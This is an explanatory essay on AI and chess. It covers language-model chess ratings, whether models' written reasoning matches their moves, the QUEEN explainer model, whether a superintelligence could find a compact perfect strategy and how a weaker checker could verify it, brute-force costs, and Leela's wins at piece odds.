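| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023), no written reasoning | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 0.4% |

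The ranges overlap so much that the order of the top few could easily change. At a rate of 0.5 per cent per move, a player has about an 18 per cent chance of trying at least one illegal move in a 40-move game.

These ratings approximate those of people playing slow games on Lichess, but other lists use different scales. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro of 1415 on Kaggle's list in April 2026, 1869 on another list later that month, and 1511 on the LLM Chess list in May. A language model's rating of 2200 therefore can't be compared with Stockfish's 3652, which comes from games between engines.

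Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* by rating both kinds of player on one scale. They rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 after 32 games each. They rated a recent Leela network, playing without search, at 2987, as reported in Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026). At those ratings, Gemini should score about one point in a hundred games against the network.

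### What the models write

A typical analysis lists a few candidate moves, follows each a short way ahead, and gives a verdict. In one example from Bhaskar and colleagues, Black can promote a pawn with check. According to the analysis, White's king will take the new queen, Black's king can then take a rook, and Black is winning by about five pawns' worth of material.

Most of what a language model writes when it reasons about chess is search carried out in text. The search is very narrow because the model uses its learned judgement to pick two or three moves and usually one reply to each, whereas a proof would have to cover every reply. Some sentences cover many lines of play at once, such as a remark that a pinned knight can't move. A correct remark of this kind is a small piece of reasoning, but it is seldom enough to show who wins.

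The models also search little. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) reports that GPT-5 at a moderate setting wrote about 17,000 tokens per move in the most unfamiliar positions tested. If GPT-5 considered a new position every ten tokens, it would cover 1,700 positions per move, more than Leela typically searches in its training games. The real number is probably much lower, since GPT-5 also has to describe the board and explain its choices. GPT-5.6 Sol's finished explanations cover about 24 single moves on average.

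The model can also lose track of the board at any move in a written line. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first move was sound 82.5 per cent of the time, but its whole predicted line was free of mistakes only 66.9 per cent of the time. In about one puzzle in six, then, it chose a sound first move but made a mistake later in the line.

### Whether the words produce the move

A language model's written reasoning may have little to do with the move that follows it. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* describes experiments in which researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model on different kinds of chess text and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

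One copy had learned to name the best move immediately. Reinforcement learning made it strong, but its written reasoning often didn't match its final move. Another copy had learned to write out the best line for four to six single moves, followed by an evaluation. It became about as strong, and its reasoning mostly matched the move it played. A separate language model judged whether the reasoning and moves matched, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the two copies was large. The first copy had evidently learned to choose good moves in some way that didn't appear in its written reasoning.

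The researchers also wrote out alpha-beta searches in ordinary sentences, with no errors in the moves, and trained a copy on those, but it performed worse. Much of the text consisted of stock phrases, and a smaller model trained on it soon predicted 71 per cent of the tokens with near certainty, compared with 24 per cent for the best-line text. Because every copy trained on the same number of tokens, this one's training text contained fewer moves and evaluations. The result shows that such text is an inefficient way to teach chess, but it does not show whether a model that already plays well would gain from a longer written search.

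### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

To test how much of a language model's play is memory, Pleiss and colleagues compared play in 500 well-known opening positions, 500 positions reached by ten random moves from each side, and 500 positions with the pieces scattered at random. Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves in 0.2, 8.2 and 51.6 per cent of these positions respectively, with as little written reasoning as its settings allowed. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2, 17 and 72 per cent.

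The rules are the same in all three groups, so a player who had fully learned them shouldn't break them more often on a strange board. The models did, which is good evidence that they relied on familiar patterns. The figures for Claude overstate the problem, though, because nearly half of its "illegal" answers were not in valid chess notation.

GPT-5 played better with more reasoning in all three kinds of position. Pleiss and colleagues used Stockfish to measure how much each move worsened the position, and counted an illegal move as the worst possible result. Moving from minimal to moderate reasoning cut the average loss by 77 per cent in the well-known positions, 85 per cent in those reached by random moves, and 65 per cent in the scattered ones. But GPT-5 wrote five times as many tokens for a scattered position as for a well-known one, so its improvement per token was much smaller in the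 scattered positions.

Pleiss and colleagues' conclusion that written reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised seems too strong. Reasoning removed nearly two-thirds of the loss on randomly scattered boards, where memory offers little help. They acknowledge that scattered positions may also be harder for reasons other than novelty, and they had no human players for comparison. Their results do show that GPT-5's reasoning was unreliable on unfamiliar boards.

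### A model trained to explain its moves

Bhaskar and colleagues built a language model, QUEEN, that reaches 2697 on the Lichess scale, close to the median grandmaster's rating on that scale. It has about 4 billion parameters, perhaps a thousandth as many as the leading general models. A Leela network inside QUEEN processes the position, and extra connections pass the results to a language model that writes the explanation.

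They first taught the language model to use these connections by asking it simple questions, such as which pieces stand on a given row, or which would attack a certain square after a few moves. GPT-5.6 Sol then supplied sample explanations, and the resulting model was rated 1782. Seven rounds of further training followed. In each round:

1. The model explained a position and named three promising moves.
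2. It explained the positions after each of those moves, going deeper when an explanation recommended a mistake.
3. Another language model combined these explanations into one for the original position.
4. The researchers discarded results that Stockfish rated worse than before, and trained the model on the rest.

QUEEN's training copies search results into the model, much as AlphaZero's does, except that the results are in words. QUEEN's strength therefore depends on earlier searches by Stockfish, Leela and QUEEN itself.

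Novaknown reported that QUEEN rates only 514 without its "engine", the Leela network. That rating comes from an early stage of training, when the full model was rated 1782. Bhaskar and colleagues never repeated the later training without the network. They also got 514 when they kept the network but skipped the simple questions. Any model that loses all 32 games gets this rating, however badly it plays. Still, the early results show that QUEEN needed both the network and the training in how to use it.

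QUEEN is also about 290 points weaker than the network inside it, so some of the network's knowledge doesn't reach its written moves. It doesn't simply copy the network, since the two chose different moves 54 per cent of the time in 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. QUEEN's explanations can be wrong even when its moves are right. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts, compared with 3.61 for Sol's own explanations, and QUEEN sometimes described tactics that weren't on the board. Sol may favour its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that QUEEN's explanations are a weakness of their method.

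### Why models that prove theorems play weak chess

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on a set of research-level mathematics problems and helped solve long-standing open problems. Its chess rating is 1996, a level that a serious amateur can reach.

Training is part of the explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an OpenAI model from December 2025 and an Anthropic model from February 2026 score 156, 157 and 156 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, but they scored 51, 60 and 21 per cent on the chess puzzles. Chess skill evidently depends on something besides general ability, and the most obvious candidate is the amount of chess in a model's training. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which plays moves without written reasoning, still outranks many reasoning models released two or three years later. QUEEN gained more than 900 points from training on chess alone.

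Language models also have difficulty keeping track of the board, though this doesn't seem to be a permanent problem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, while playing a set of unfamiliar games, kept precise notes of objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand of its own. But those games show the player the result of every action, while a chess player has to work out future positions without seeing them. Misplacing one bishop can make the rest of the analysis wrong.

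Mistakes also do more damage in chess than in mathematics. A chess player gets one attempt at each move, and a single blunder can undo thirty good ones, while someone looking for a proof can fail a hundred times before finding one, and a checked proof stays correct. Most chess positions have no known short argument that settles them, so although Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes chess as a game that "relies on reasoning", a player has to depend on judgement and on calculating particular lines.

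This can't explain most of the present gap, though. The Leela network plays the same game without search and is nearly 800 points stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Language models could probably improve a great deal with more chess training before the nature of the game became the main obstacle. Matching the best engines after that would be harder, because search adds hundreds of points even to strong networks.

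### Writing an engine instead

A language model that can write and run code doesn't have to play chess in words. It could download Stockfish, or write a short program with the rules, alpha-beta pruning and a rough count of material. The short program would examine more positions in a second than a model could describe in a million tokens. Even a modest engine would beat today's models. The strongest engine used to calibrate the public rating list is rated 2357, and it has won 63 of its 64 games there and drawn the other.

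Ratings of language models that choose chess moves by reasoning in words are weak evidence of how well those models could play if they could use any method. A superintelligence asked to win a chess game would presumably use an engine, just as a person uses a calculator to multiply large numbers.

Writing an engine takes reasoning, but the engine then finds its moves by search and doesn't prove them correct. A program could also use proved rules, as Allis's did in Connect Four. To solve chess this way, a superintelligence would have to discover and prove rules that settle enormous numbers of positions at once, leaving few enough for the program to search.

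## Ordinary chess: could a perfect strategy be compressed?

On 3 September 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that few chess moves are "not utterly stupid" and that chess would one day be fully solved. Chess.com replied "Skill issue". Raw Story's *Elon Musk humiliated in public spat with world's biggest chess website* (2026) reproduces the argument that followed. Chess.com wrote that there are about 40 orders of magnitude more possible games than atoms in the observable universe, and that anyone solving chess would have to "map them all". Musk answered that there are about 40 orders of magnitude fewer legal positions than atoms, and that superintelligence would "figure out ways to solve and compress" that people could not comprehend.

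Gomez (2026) noted in *Chess Website Humiliates Elon Musk on X* that one side was counting games and the other positions. Both were roughly right. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, compared with Shannon's 10^120 games and 5 × 10^44 positions, so Musk was off by about five orders of magnitude. But neither number supports the conclusion drawn from it.

A solution to chess doesn't have to cover every possible game. Schaeffer's team solved checkers by examining about one position in 3.6 million, and a pairing rule wins Hex on a 10×11 board without any search. Chess.com was wrong to claim otherwise, and Raw Story repeated the mistake when it called a solution "physically impossible" because a computer the size of the universe couldn't store every game.

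Musk's count of chess positions doesn't show that a complete table of them can be compressed. A record of 5 × 10^44 coin tosses would have as many entries as that table, and it almost certainly couldn't be compressed. Nim can have far more positions than chess, yet Bouton's rule covers them all. Musk's remark about stupid moves is only partly right, because a proof can ignore one player's bad moves but has to cover all of the opponent's moves, including the bad ones.

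Landymore (2026) objected in *Elon Musk Is Insisting He Knows More About Chess Than Chess.com* that nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible. This uncertainty affects whether anyone will find a compressed strategy, but whether one exists is a mathematical question with a definite answer.

### A description that is both short and fast

A perfect strategy for chess already has a short description. A program containing the rules and minimax would take up a few kilobytes and would play perfectly if it could finish. Without storing positions, it would have to work through the game tree, which has at least 10^29,241 games by Labelle's count. Alpha-beta pruning with ideal move ordering would still leave about 10^14,600 games.

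A player with a complete table could look up each move at once, but the table would take about 2 × 10^44 bits, even at the 0.35 bits per position of the seven-piece tables. With one silicon atom for each bit, it would be a ball of silicon nearly 200 kilometres across.

Nobody has found a description of a perfect strategy that is both short and fast to use. Suppose "short" means at most an exabyte (10^18 bytes), which a large data centre can store, and "fast" means at most an hour per move. Fitting the complete table into an exabyte would require compressing it by a further factor of 2 × 10^25. Considine's method stored some Breakthrough positions at 12 million per byte, but at that rate the chess table would still be about 4 × 10^19 times too large.

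However, a strategy may be much easier to compress than the table. It needs to cover only the positions that can arise when a player follows it, and it can leave some of the work to a search during play, as Takizawa's Othello player does. The table also has only one correct version, because every position has exactly one value, whereas a player in a drawn position might have ten moves that keep the draw. If so, there are vast numbers of perfect strategies, and finding a compact one requires only that one of them be simple.

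The rules for king and rook against king show the difference. A player who follows them always wins, but they don't give the distance to mate that a table might store. The poor compression of the endgame tables is therefore stronger evidence against a compact strong solution of chess than against a compact weak one.

### Most functions have no small circuit

In 1949 Shannon proved that almost every function with many yes-or-no inputs needs an enormous circuit. His argument uses only counting and is easy to apply to chess.

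Chess has about 5 × 10^44 legal positions, so we can number them all with 149 binary digits, because 2^149 is about 7 × 10^44. There are 2^(5 × 10^44) ways to assign "yes" or "no" to every position, and one of them correctly answers "Can White force a win?" for each position.

There are at most (16(*s* + 149)²)^*s* circuits with *s* gates, because each gate combines two bits in one of 16 ways and takes each of its two inputs from another gate or from one of the 149 digits. For *s* = 10^42, this is about 2^(2.8 × 10^44), so circuits of that size can produce fewer than one in 2^(2 × 10^44) of the possible sets of answers. If somebody had decided the result of every chess position by tossing a coin, a short and fast description of the results would almost certainly not exist.

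But the results follow from the rules of chess, which fit into a few kilobytes. There are only about 2^80,000 programs of up to 10 kilobytes, so the functions they describe are a tiny share of the total, and the counting argument doesn't apply to such a small group. Some functions with short descriptions need huge circuits, including the one Stockmeyer and Meyer constructed, while others, such as testing for divisibility by four, need only a few gates.

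It can also be very hard to tell which kind a function is. If you encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on using a standard cipher with a fixed key, ordinary compression programs can't shrink the output, yet a few kilobytes of code can produce it almost instantly. Likewise, a short program could exist that generates a table of chess results, even if every compressor people have tried fails to shrink the table.

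Nobody has proved that a circuit for ordinary chess has to be large. This is only weak evidence that a small one exists, because such proofs are hard to find even for much simpler functions. Since the 1970s, researchers had tried to find a specific linear calculation that provably needs more than a fixed number of gates per input, even when the circuit's design is unrestricted (Maier 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). No one succeeded until November 2026, when OpenAI's AI system proved this for one such calculation.

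### Playing perfectly without a proof

A player can choose the right move before anyone has shown that it is right. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, gives an example in which a player chooses between a safe move, which leads to a draw, and a risky one. The opponent has many replies to the risky move, and only the last one the player would check wins for the opponent. A player who runs out of time before checking that reply hasn't shown that the risky move loses, but can still choose the safe move, which is correct.

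The same could be true of existing engines. Stockfish and its evaluation network together take up around 100 megabytes. If chess is a draw and Stockfish, given an hour per move, never loses from the starting position, then millions of people already have a short and fast perfect strategy on their computers, though nobody would know it. Even after a million games without a loss, we could conclude only that its chance of losing another game of the same kind was probably below three in a million. That limit would not apply to games against an opponent trained to find its weaknesses, like the one that beat KataGo.

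Proving that chess is a draw requires showing that each side can avoid losing. Mhalla and Prost (2013) showed this for a version of chess on a 5×5 board in *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved*. They adapted Stockfish to the small board and produced a strategy for each side that secures at least a draw against every reply. The game was manageable because the pawns quickly block or capture each other and early promotions often lead to quick checkmates.

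A proof that White wins would need only one winning strategy. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) defines what such a strategy must achieve in endgames. A position counts as won if the strategy gives mate at once, or if every legal reply to its move leads to another won position. One way to verify that a strategy wins is to build up the set of won positions by computer. Another is to prove general statements about the strategy, such as that its moves always preserve some property and that the game must end, and then combine them.

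For a draw, the second approach means finding a set of positions that White can always stay inside. The set must meet four conditions:

- It contains the starting position.
- When White is to move, at least one move leads to another position in the set.
- When Black is to move, every move leads to another position in the set.
- White isn't in checkmate in any of its positions.

A similar set for Black would complete the proof. Neither set needs to record which positions have already occurred, because Seven proves that the repetition rules don't change the value of chess.

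These conditions don't require White's set to be listed position by position. In Penrose's position, the set is every position in which the locked pieces haven't moved and the king is on a safe light square, and a few sentences are enough to show that it meets the conditions. For ordinary chess, the set would have to allow for open positions, endgames and every kind of promotion. A superintelligence would need a description of the set short enough to write down, and a proof that no Black move leads out of it.

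### How a weaker checker could verify the answer

Checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding it. The Fourier result that Maier describes came with a formal proof written for the proof checker Lean. Within a day, a blogger who writes as Ikesan had rebuilt and rechecked it on an Apple M1 Max computer, which took about four hours. Lean accepted the theorems and correctly rejected a version that Ikesan had deliberately altered. If a superintelligence found a chess proof of similar length, people could check it the same way.

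That wouldn't work if the shortest proof had 10^30 steps. But computer scientists know how to verify some claims without reading a full proof, by asking the solver random questions.

Suppose a superintelligence offers a compact program that gives a value for every position, including the move counts. These values are all correct if the program gets every finished game right and each other value follows from the values one move later. A position that breaks this rule is a *bad* position. Testing a million random positions isn't enough, because if about three in a million were bad, the test would have a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. A program that passed could therefore still have more than 10^39 bad positions.

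In an *interactive proof*, the superintelligence claims that the number of bad positions is exactly zero and then defends this claim in rounds. The checker first turns the definition of "bad" into an arithmetic formula whose inputs are binary digits. The formula gives 1 for a bad position and 0 for any other. Multiplication can represent "and", and 1 − *A* can represent "not *A*". The number of bad positions is the sum of this formula over every combination of 0s and 1s. The exchange then works like this:

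1. The solver leaves the first digit as an unknown, *x*, adds up the formula over all the other digits, and sends the result, *g*(*x*).
2. The checker confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) equals the claimed total, which is zero.
3. The checker replaces the first digit with a random number *r* from a very large range. The solver must now show that the sum over the remaining digits is *g*(*r*).
4. They repeat this for every digit. At the end there is nothing left to add up, and the checker calculates the formula's value directly.

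If the claim is false, the correct *g* would fail the test in step 2, so the solver has to send an incorrect one. Two different formulas in which the highest power of *x* is *d* can agree at no more than *d* values of *x*. If the checker picks *r* from *p* possible numbers, the incorrect formula gives the correct value at *r* with probability at most *d*/*p*. If it gives a wrong value, the solver has to defend another false claim in the next round, and the checker's final calculation exposes a claim that is still false at the end. With random numbers of a hundred digits, a false claim would have practically no chance of being accepted.

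*Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) contains a proof that applies the same idea to statements that alternate "there is" and "for every". The claim that White can avoid losing has this form, as in the short proof of Zermelo's theorem. The result, IP = PSPACE, is that a checker with limited time can verify exactly the problems in PSPACE this way. The checker's work depends on the length of the game and of a position's description, not directly on the number of positions, so an ordinary computer could probably verify the value of chess by questioning a powerful enough solver.

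A *probabilistically checkable proof* works without a conversation. The solver writes the proof in a code that spreads any error over much of the text. The checker may need to read only three bits, chosen at random, to have about an even chance of rejecting a false proof. Forty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting one to about one in a trillion.

Both methods save work for the checker, but not for the solver. In step 1, the solver has to add up a formula over at least as many cases as there are chess positions, unless it knows a shortcut. Even if a superintelligence had guessed a perfect compact program, it couldn't answer the questions without calculating these sums. A probabilistically checkable proof is also longer than the ordinary proof it replaces, so such a version of the brute-force proof would be too large to store.

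If a proof is too long to send, the solver can commit to its text with a short code and then reveal only the bits the checker requests. This assumes that the solver can't break the cryptography behind the code, which is risky to assume about a superintelligence. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects algorithms found by AI to break some of the cryptographic systems now in use. The interactive proof described above doesn't have this weakness, because it works even against a solver with unlimited computing power.

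### What brute force would cost

The fastest supercomputers perform somewhat more than 10^18 arithmetic operations a second. Suppose a computer could examine a whole position in each operation, which is very generous. Examining 5 × 10^44 positions would still take 5 × 10^26 seconds, or about 1.6 × 10^19 years, which is roughly a billion times the age of the universe.

Energy is less of an obstacle in theory. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Erasing one bit for each position would therefore take at least 1.4 × 10^24 joules. Humanity would take over 2,000 years to use that much energy at its present rate, but the Sun gives it off in about four thousandths of a second.

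Real computers are far from this limit. A good supercomputer of the mid-2020s performs around 6 × 10^10 operations per joule. At that efficiency, even one operation per position would use about eight months of the Sun's entire energy output, and a thousand operations per position would use more than 600 years of it.

A weak solution would require examining far fewer positions. The next table extrapolates the number from checkers and Othello in two ways. The first assumes that chess would need the same share of its positions examined as each of those games did. But that share was much smaller in Othello, which has more positions, so the second assumes that the number examined grows as a fixed power of the total. That power is about 0.68 to match checkers or 0.65 to match Othello.

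| Assumption | Positions examined | Time at 10^18 a second | Minimum energy, in joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position | 5 × 10^44 | 1.6 × 10^19 years | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Same share as checkers (extrapolation) | 1.4 × 10^38 | 4 trillion years | 4 × 10^17 |
| Same share as Othello (extrapolation) | 7 × 10^34 | 2 billion years | 2 × 10^14 |
| Same power as checkers (extrapolation) | 3 × 10^30 | 110,000 years | 10^10 |
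| Same power as Othello (extrapolation) | 10^29 | 3,300 years | 3 × 10^8 |

The extrapolations differ by a factor of more than a billion, which shows how much the time needed to solve chess depends on the size of the proof. They vary too widely to establish how long it would take. Under the last assumption, a thousand of these imaginary computers would finish in just over three years.

Some differences between the games suggest that chess is harder than that. Forced captures soon bring checkers games into the endgame tables, which cover positions with up to ten of the original 24 pieces. Chess players can put off captures for a long time, and the complete chess tables cover positions with only up to seven of the original 32. Othello always ends within 60 moves, while chess games can last much longer. But nearly all legal chess positions contain promoted pieces, and a good strategy could prevent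 most of those positions from arising.

Schaeffer said after solving checkers that chess would need a breakthrough such as quantum computing. The best-known quantum method for game trees needs a number of steps close to the square root of the number of games. For chess that would still be at least 10^14,600 steps, about as many as alpha-beta pruning needs with ideal move ordering. A quantum computer would therefore also need a way to exploit the fact that chess has far fewer positions than games.

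### Whether chess is a draw

Most experts believe that chess is a draw, and games between the strongest players support this. In recent world championship finals in correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may consult engines, nearly every game has been a draw. Organisers of engine tournaments often start games from openings that favour one side, because the top engines would otherwise draw too often. Draws have also become more common as play has improved. If White had a forced win that was fairly easy to find, we would expect stronger players to win more often with White.

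If White has a forced win, White must have made a mistake in every one of these drawn games. That seems unlikely if the mistakes are independent, but they might all have the same cause. In Connect Four, only one of the seven opening moves wins. If only one first move won in chess, and strong players hardly ever chose it, White could give up the win on the first move of nearly every game. Engines also learn from similar data and search in similar ways, so a thousand draws between them may be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent draws.

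Experts have a mixed record on such questions. They correctly expected checkers and Othello to be draws, but expert players missed a long win in Connect Four, and theorists missed long wins in the endgame of two bishops against a knight. Chess variants don't settle the question either. Gardner's 5×5 game is a draw, while White wins losing chess, in which players must capture when they can and try to lose all their pieces.

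A draw is still the most likely outcome with perfect play, perhaps with a probability well over 95 per cent. A forced win for Black is the least likely outcome, since it would mean that all 20 of White's first moves lose.

Whether engines already play perfectly is a separate question. Musk had earlier predicted that chess would be "essentially fully solved" within ten years. Outlook India quotes Emil Sutovsky, the chief executive of FIDE, who replied that engines had hardly advanced for a few years and that even nine-piece positions were out of reach. Peter Heine Nielsen, who has coached world champions Viswanathan Anand and Magnus Carlsen, was more sympathetic, saying that chess was close to solved "for practical purposes". In Odisha TV's fuller version of his remarks, he added that a computer gives "a very precise answer" to any reasonable question.

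Precise answers can be wrong, though, as engines' scores for Penrose's drawn position show. Ratings also show that the two best engines, Stockfish and Leela, can't both be perfect. In April 2026 Stockfish was 208 points ahead on a widely used list, which corresponds to an expected score of about 77 per cent against Leela. Two perfect engines that took each side of every opening equally often would score 50 per cent each.

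That result applies to the openings used for the list, which can be much sharper than the normal starting position. Both engines might still be able to draw from the normal starting position against any opponent. If chess is a draw, a loss from that position would show that the loser had made a mistake. We would learn very little from another draw, because two players who both make mistakes can also draw.

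### What the AI mathematics of 2026 suggests

The strongest reason to take Musk's prediction seriously is that AI systems found methods in 2026 that experts had not expected to exist. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, is one of the most common calculations in computing. Since 1965 the standard method for *N* samples had taken about *N* log *N* operations, and many researchers thought that no method could do fundamentally better. In October, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI published a very slightly faster method. On 24 November OpenAI proved that about *N* times the square root of log *N* operations are enough, and that no method using the standard kind of circuit can use fewer.

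The new method did not contradict any theorem. According to Maier, Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that about *N* log *N* operations are necessary if no constant in the circuit is larger than one. OpenAI's result shows that fewer operations can be enough when larger constants are allowed, a case the theorem did not cover.

The same distinction applies to chess. The exponential-time theorem rules out any AI system finding a method that quickly settles every position on boards of every size. But the belief that ordinary chess has no compact perfect strategy is unproven, like the one about the Fourier transform.

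For one version of the transform, the new method processes many inputs together and predicts the result with a fairly simple formula that is right in almost every place. The places where the formula fails are known in advance, so the method can correct them separately. A compressed chess strategy might similarly combine a rule that is nearly always right with a way to identify the exceptions. But the transform has an exact algebraic structure that makes it possible to locate the exceptions, and nobody has found anything like it in chess.

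The gain is also tiny compared with what solving chess would require. Maier calculates that for a million samples the new method could save at most a factor of four or five, before counting overhead that could cancel the saving. A solver checking 10^18 positions a second would have to reduce the work of covering every chess position by a factor of more than 10^19 to finish in a year.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is even less useful at realistic sizes. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true and counts the ways to make it true. But Szeider showed that OpenAI's separate algorithm still tries every possibility for any formula that a computer could store.

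AI systems have also proved that some hoped-for methods don't exist. The method taught in schools for multiplying two *n*×*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. Aaronson reports that OpenAI proved the lowest possible power is exactly 9/4, although many computer scientists had been confident that it could come down almost to 2. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved that the *permanent*, a sum similar to the determinant of a matrix, has no polynomial-size circuit that uses only addition and multiplication. Aaronson describes proving this as a long-standing warm-up for proving that P and NP are different, and now thinks a proof that they are different is "not far".

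These results should make us less confident in expert opinion about chess in either direction. The Fourier transform turned out to be easier than many had expected, and matrix multiplication harder. But these results are a selective sample, because surprising results attract the most attention. Aaronson notes that one of the other major theorems released in October confirmed something that had never been in serious doubt.

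Musk may also be right that people wouldn't understand the solution. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October, Aaronson wrote that humans had understood almost none of the proofs, although Lean had checked some of them. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years on one of the problems, called part of its solution "alien craziness". A compact proof about chess might be just as strange and still be correct.

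Gardner's 5×5 chess would be a good place to look for a compressed strategy. Mhalla and Prost's two strategies already prove that the game is a draw, so an AI system could try to find a much shorter proof. If it succeeded, researchers could move to slightly larger boards and measure how quickly the shortest known proof grows. If its length grew about as fast as the number of positions, the method would be unlikely to work on the ordinary board.

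## Odds games and the limits of superintelligence

A stronger chess player can even up a game by giving *odds*, which means starting without one or more pieces. Almost everyone believes that a side missing a rook loses against perfect play, though nobody has proved it, so a solution to chess would be of little use to that side. Yet versions of Leela trained for odds games now beat grandmasters from such positions. Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from chess about what a superintelligence could achieve from a disadvantage.

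### Results by handicap and time limit

*Blitz* gives each player about three to five minutes for the whole game, often plus a second or two per move. *Classical* games are much slower. The results below come from Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), grandmaster Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), and two posts by the Leela project, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman runs the odds programs on his home computers.

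| Leela starts without | Time per player | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | Aleksandr Lenderman, a grandmaster | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| A rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
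| A queen (the opponent starts without a knight) | 3 minutes + 1 second | Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster | Lost 14–20 |

The 90-minute games took place in Jerusalem in November 2025, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed on up to 12 boards at once, using one graphics card for nearly all the rook-odds games. Its results correspond to a rating of 2321, roughly the level of a FIDE master. Its true rating may be higher, because most of its opponents were 12 to 23 years old, and young players are often better than their official ratings.

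People needed to play very accurately to beat it. Lichess gives each player an accuracy score based on Stockfish's analysis. Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with a score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92 per cent.

Extra time helps people a great deal. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in the classical games. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in classical chess, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. The world's best players should therefore still win slow games with an extra knight. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin took four points from the first seven games of a slow knight-odds match, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

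Only Xiong won a public challenge to score more than half the points over 30 games against Leela playing without its queen. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slightly slower of the two blitz speeds. The next best score was 25–32, and nobody else came close. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which is a lot to play in a few minutes.

The programs have also improved quickly. In February 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* predicted that the rook-odds version would perform at a rating between 2300 and 2500 in games of medium length. By the end of 2025, that version was beating grandmasters by wide margins in games of that length.

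Results from casual games are less reliable. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post that charts thousands of them, suggests that people who start winning move on to harder handicaps, while those who keep losing carry on playing. People may also copy Leela's fast pace, and a commenter adds that they may resign early because the games are unrated and they can always have a rematch.

### How Leela wins from lost positions

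In a lost position, every legal move counts as perfect play, including one that gives away another piece. A table of wins, draws and losses gives the losing side no reason to prefer one move to another.

Against a person, the choice between losing moves matters. Suppose White has two moves that both lose. After the first, almost any reply wins for Black, who finds one 99 per cent of the time. After the second, only one reply wins, and Black finds it 60 per cent of the time. Minimax gives both moves the same value, but White should play the second. In the thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Kaufman applies this to a real position, where giving up a rook would have been like resigning, but a king move allowed a checkmate that even a grandmaster might miss.

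The risk of a serious mistake adds up over a long game. A player who has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding one on each move has only about an even chance of getting through 70 moves without one. A player with an extra queen may survive one serious mistake, but several are usually enough to lose.

Leela's developers train it to take advantage of this. In Kaufman's thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a developer who posts as lucario6607 explains that one network plays hundreds of thousands of games against another that imitates people, starting each game a piece down. The two never swap sides, so the first network learns to expect strong play from its own side and human play from the other.

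Ordinary search rejects a trap even if most people would fall into it, because as the search goes deeper it concentrates on the opponent's best replies and finds the answer to the trap. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) solves this problem by fixing how often the program tries each of the opponent's replies. After trying a set number of replies in a position, the program records how often it has tried each one, and from then on it picks replies at random in those proportions. A tempting mistake that got 40 per cent of the early tries keeps getting 40 per cent, however bad it turns out to be. The program searches its own moves in the usual way.

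Joshi tested both methods without a queen against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, too much calculation made Leela worse at winning from lost positions. When the opponent's replies in the search were held fixed, more calculation kept helping. This change added about 150 points to Leela's rating against people online.

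Leela also avoids exchanging pieces because, as Kaufman puts it, being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. Matthew Sadler, another grandmaster, notes that maintaining tension matters much more in odds games than playing the best moves, and that the program often has to accept an even worse position to create chances. Kaufman's tests suggest that this style also works better than that of normal engines for giving odds to programs trained on human games, and that its advantage is probably smaller when the opponent is a conventional engine.

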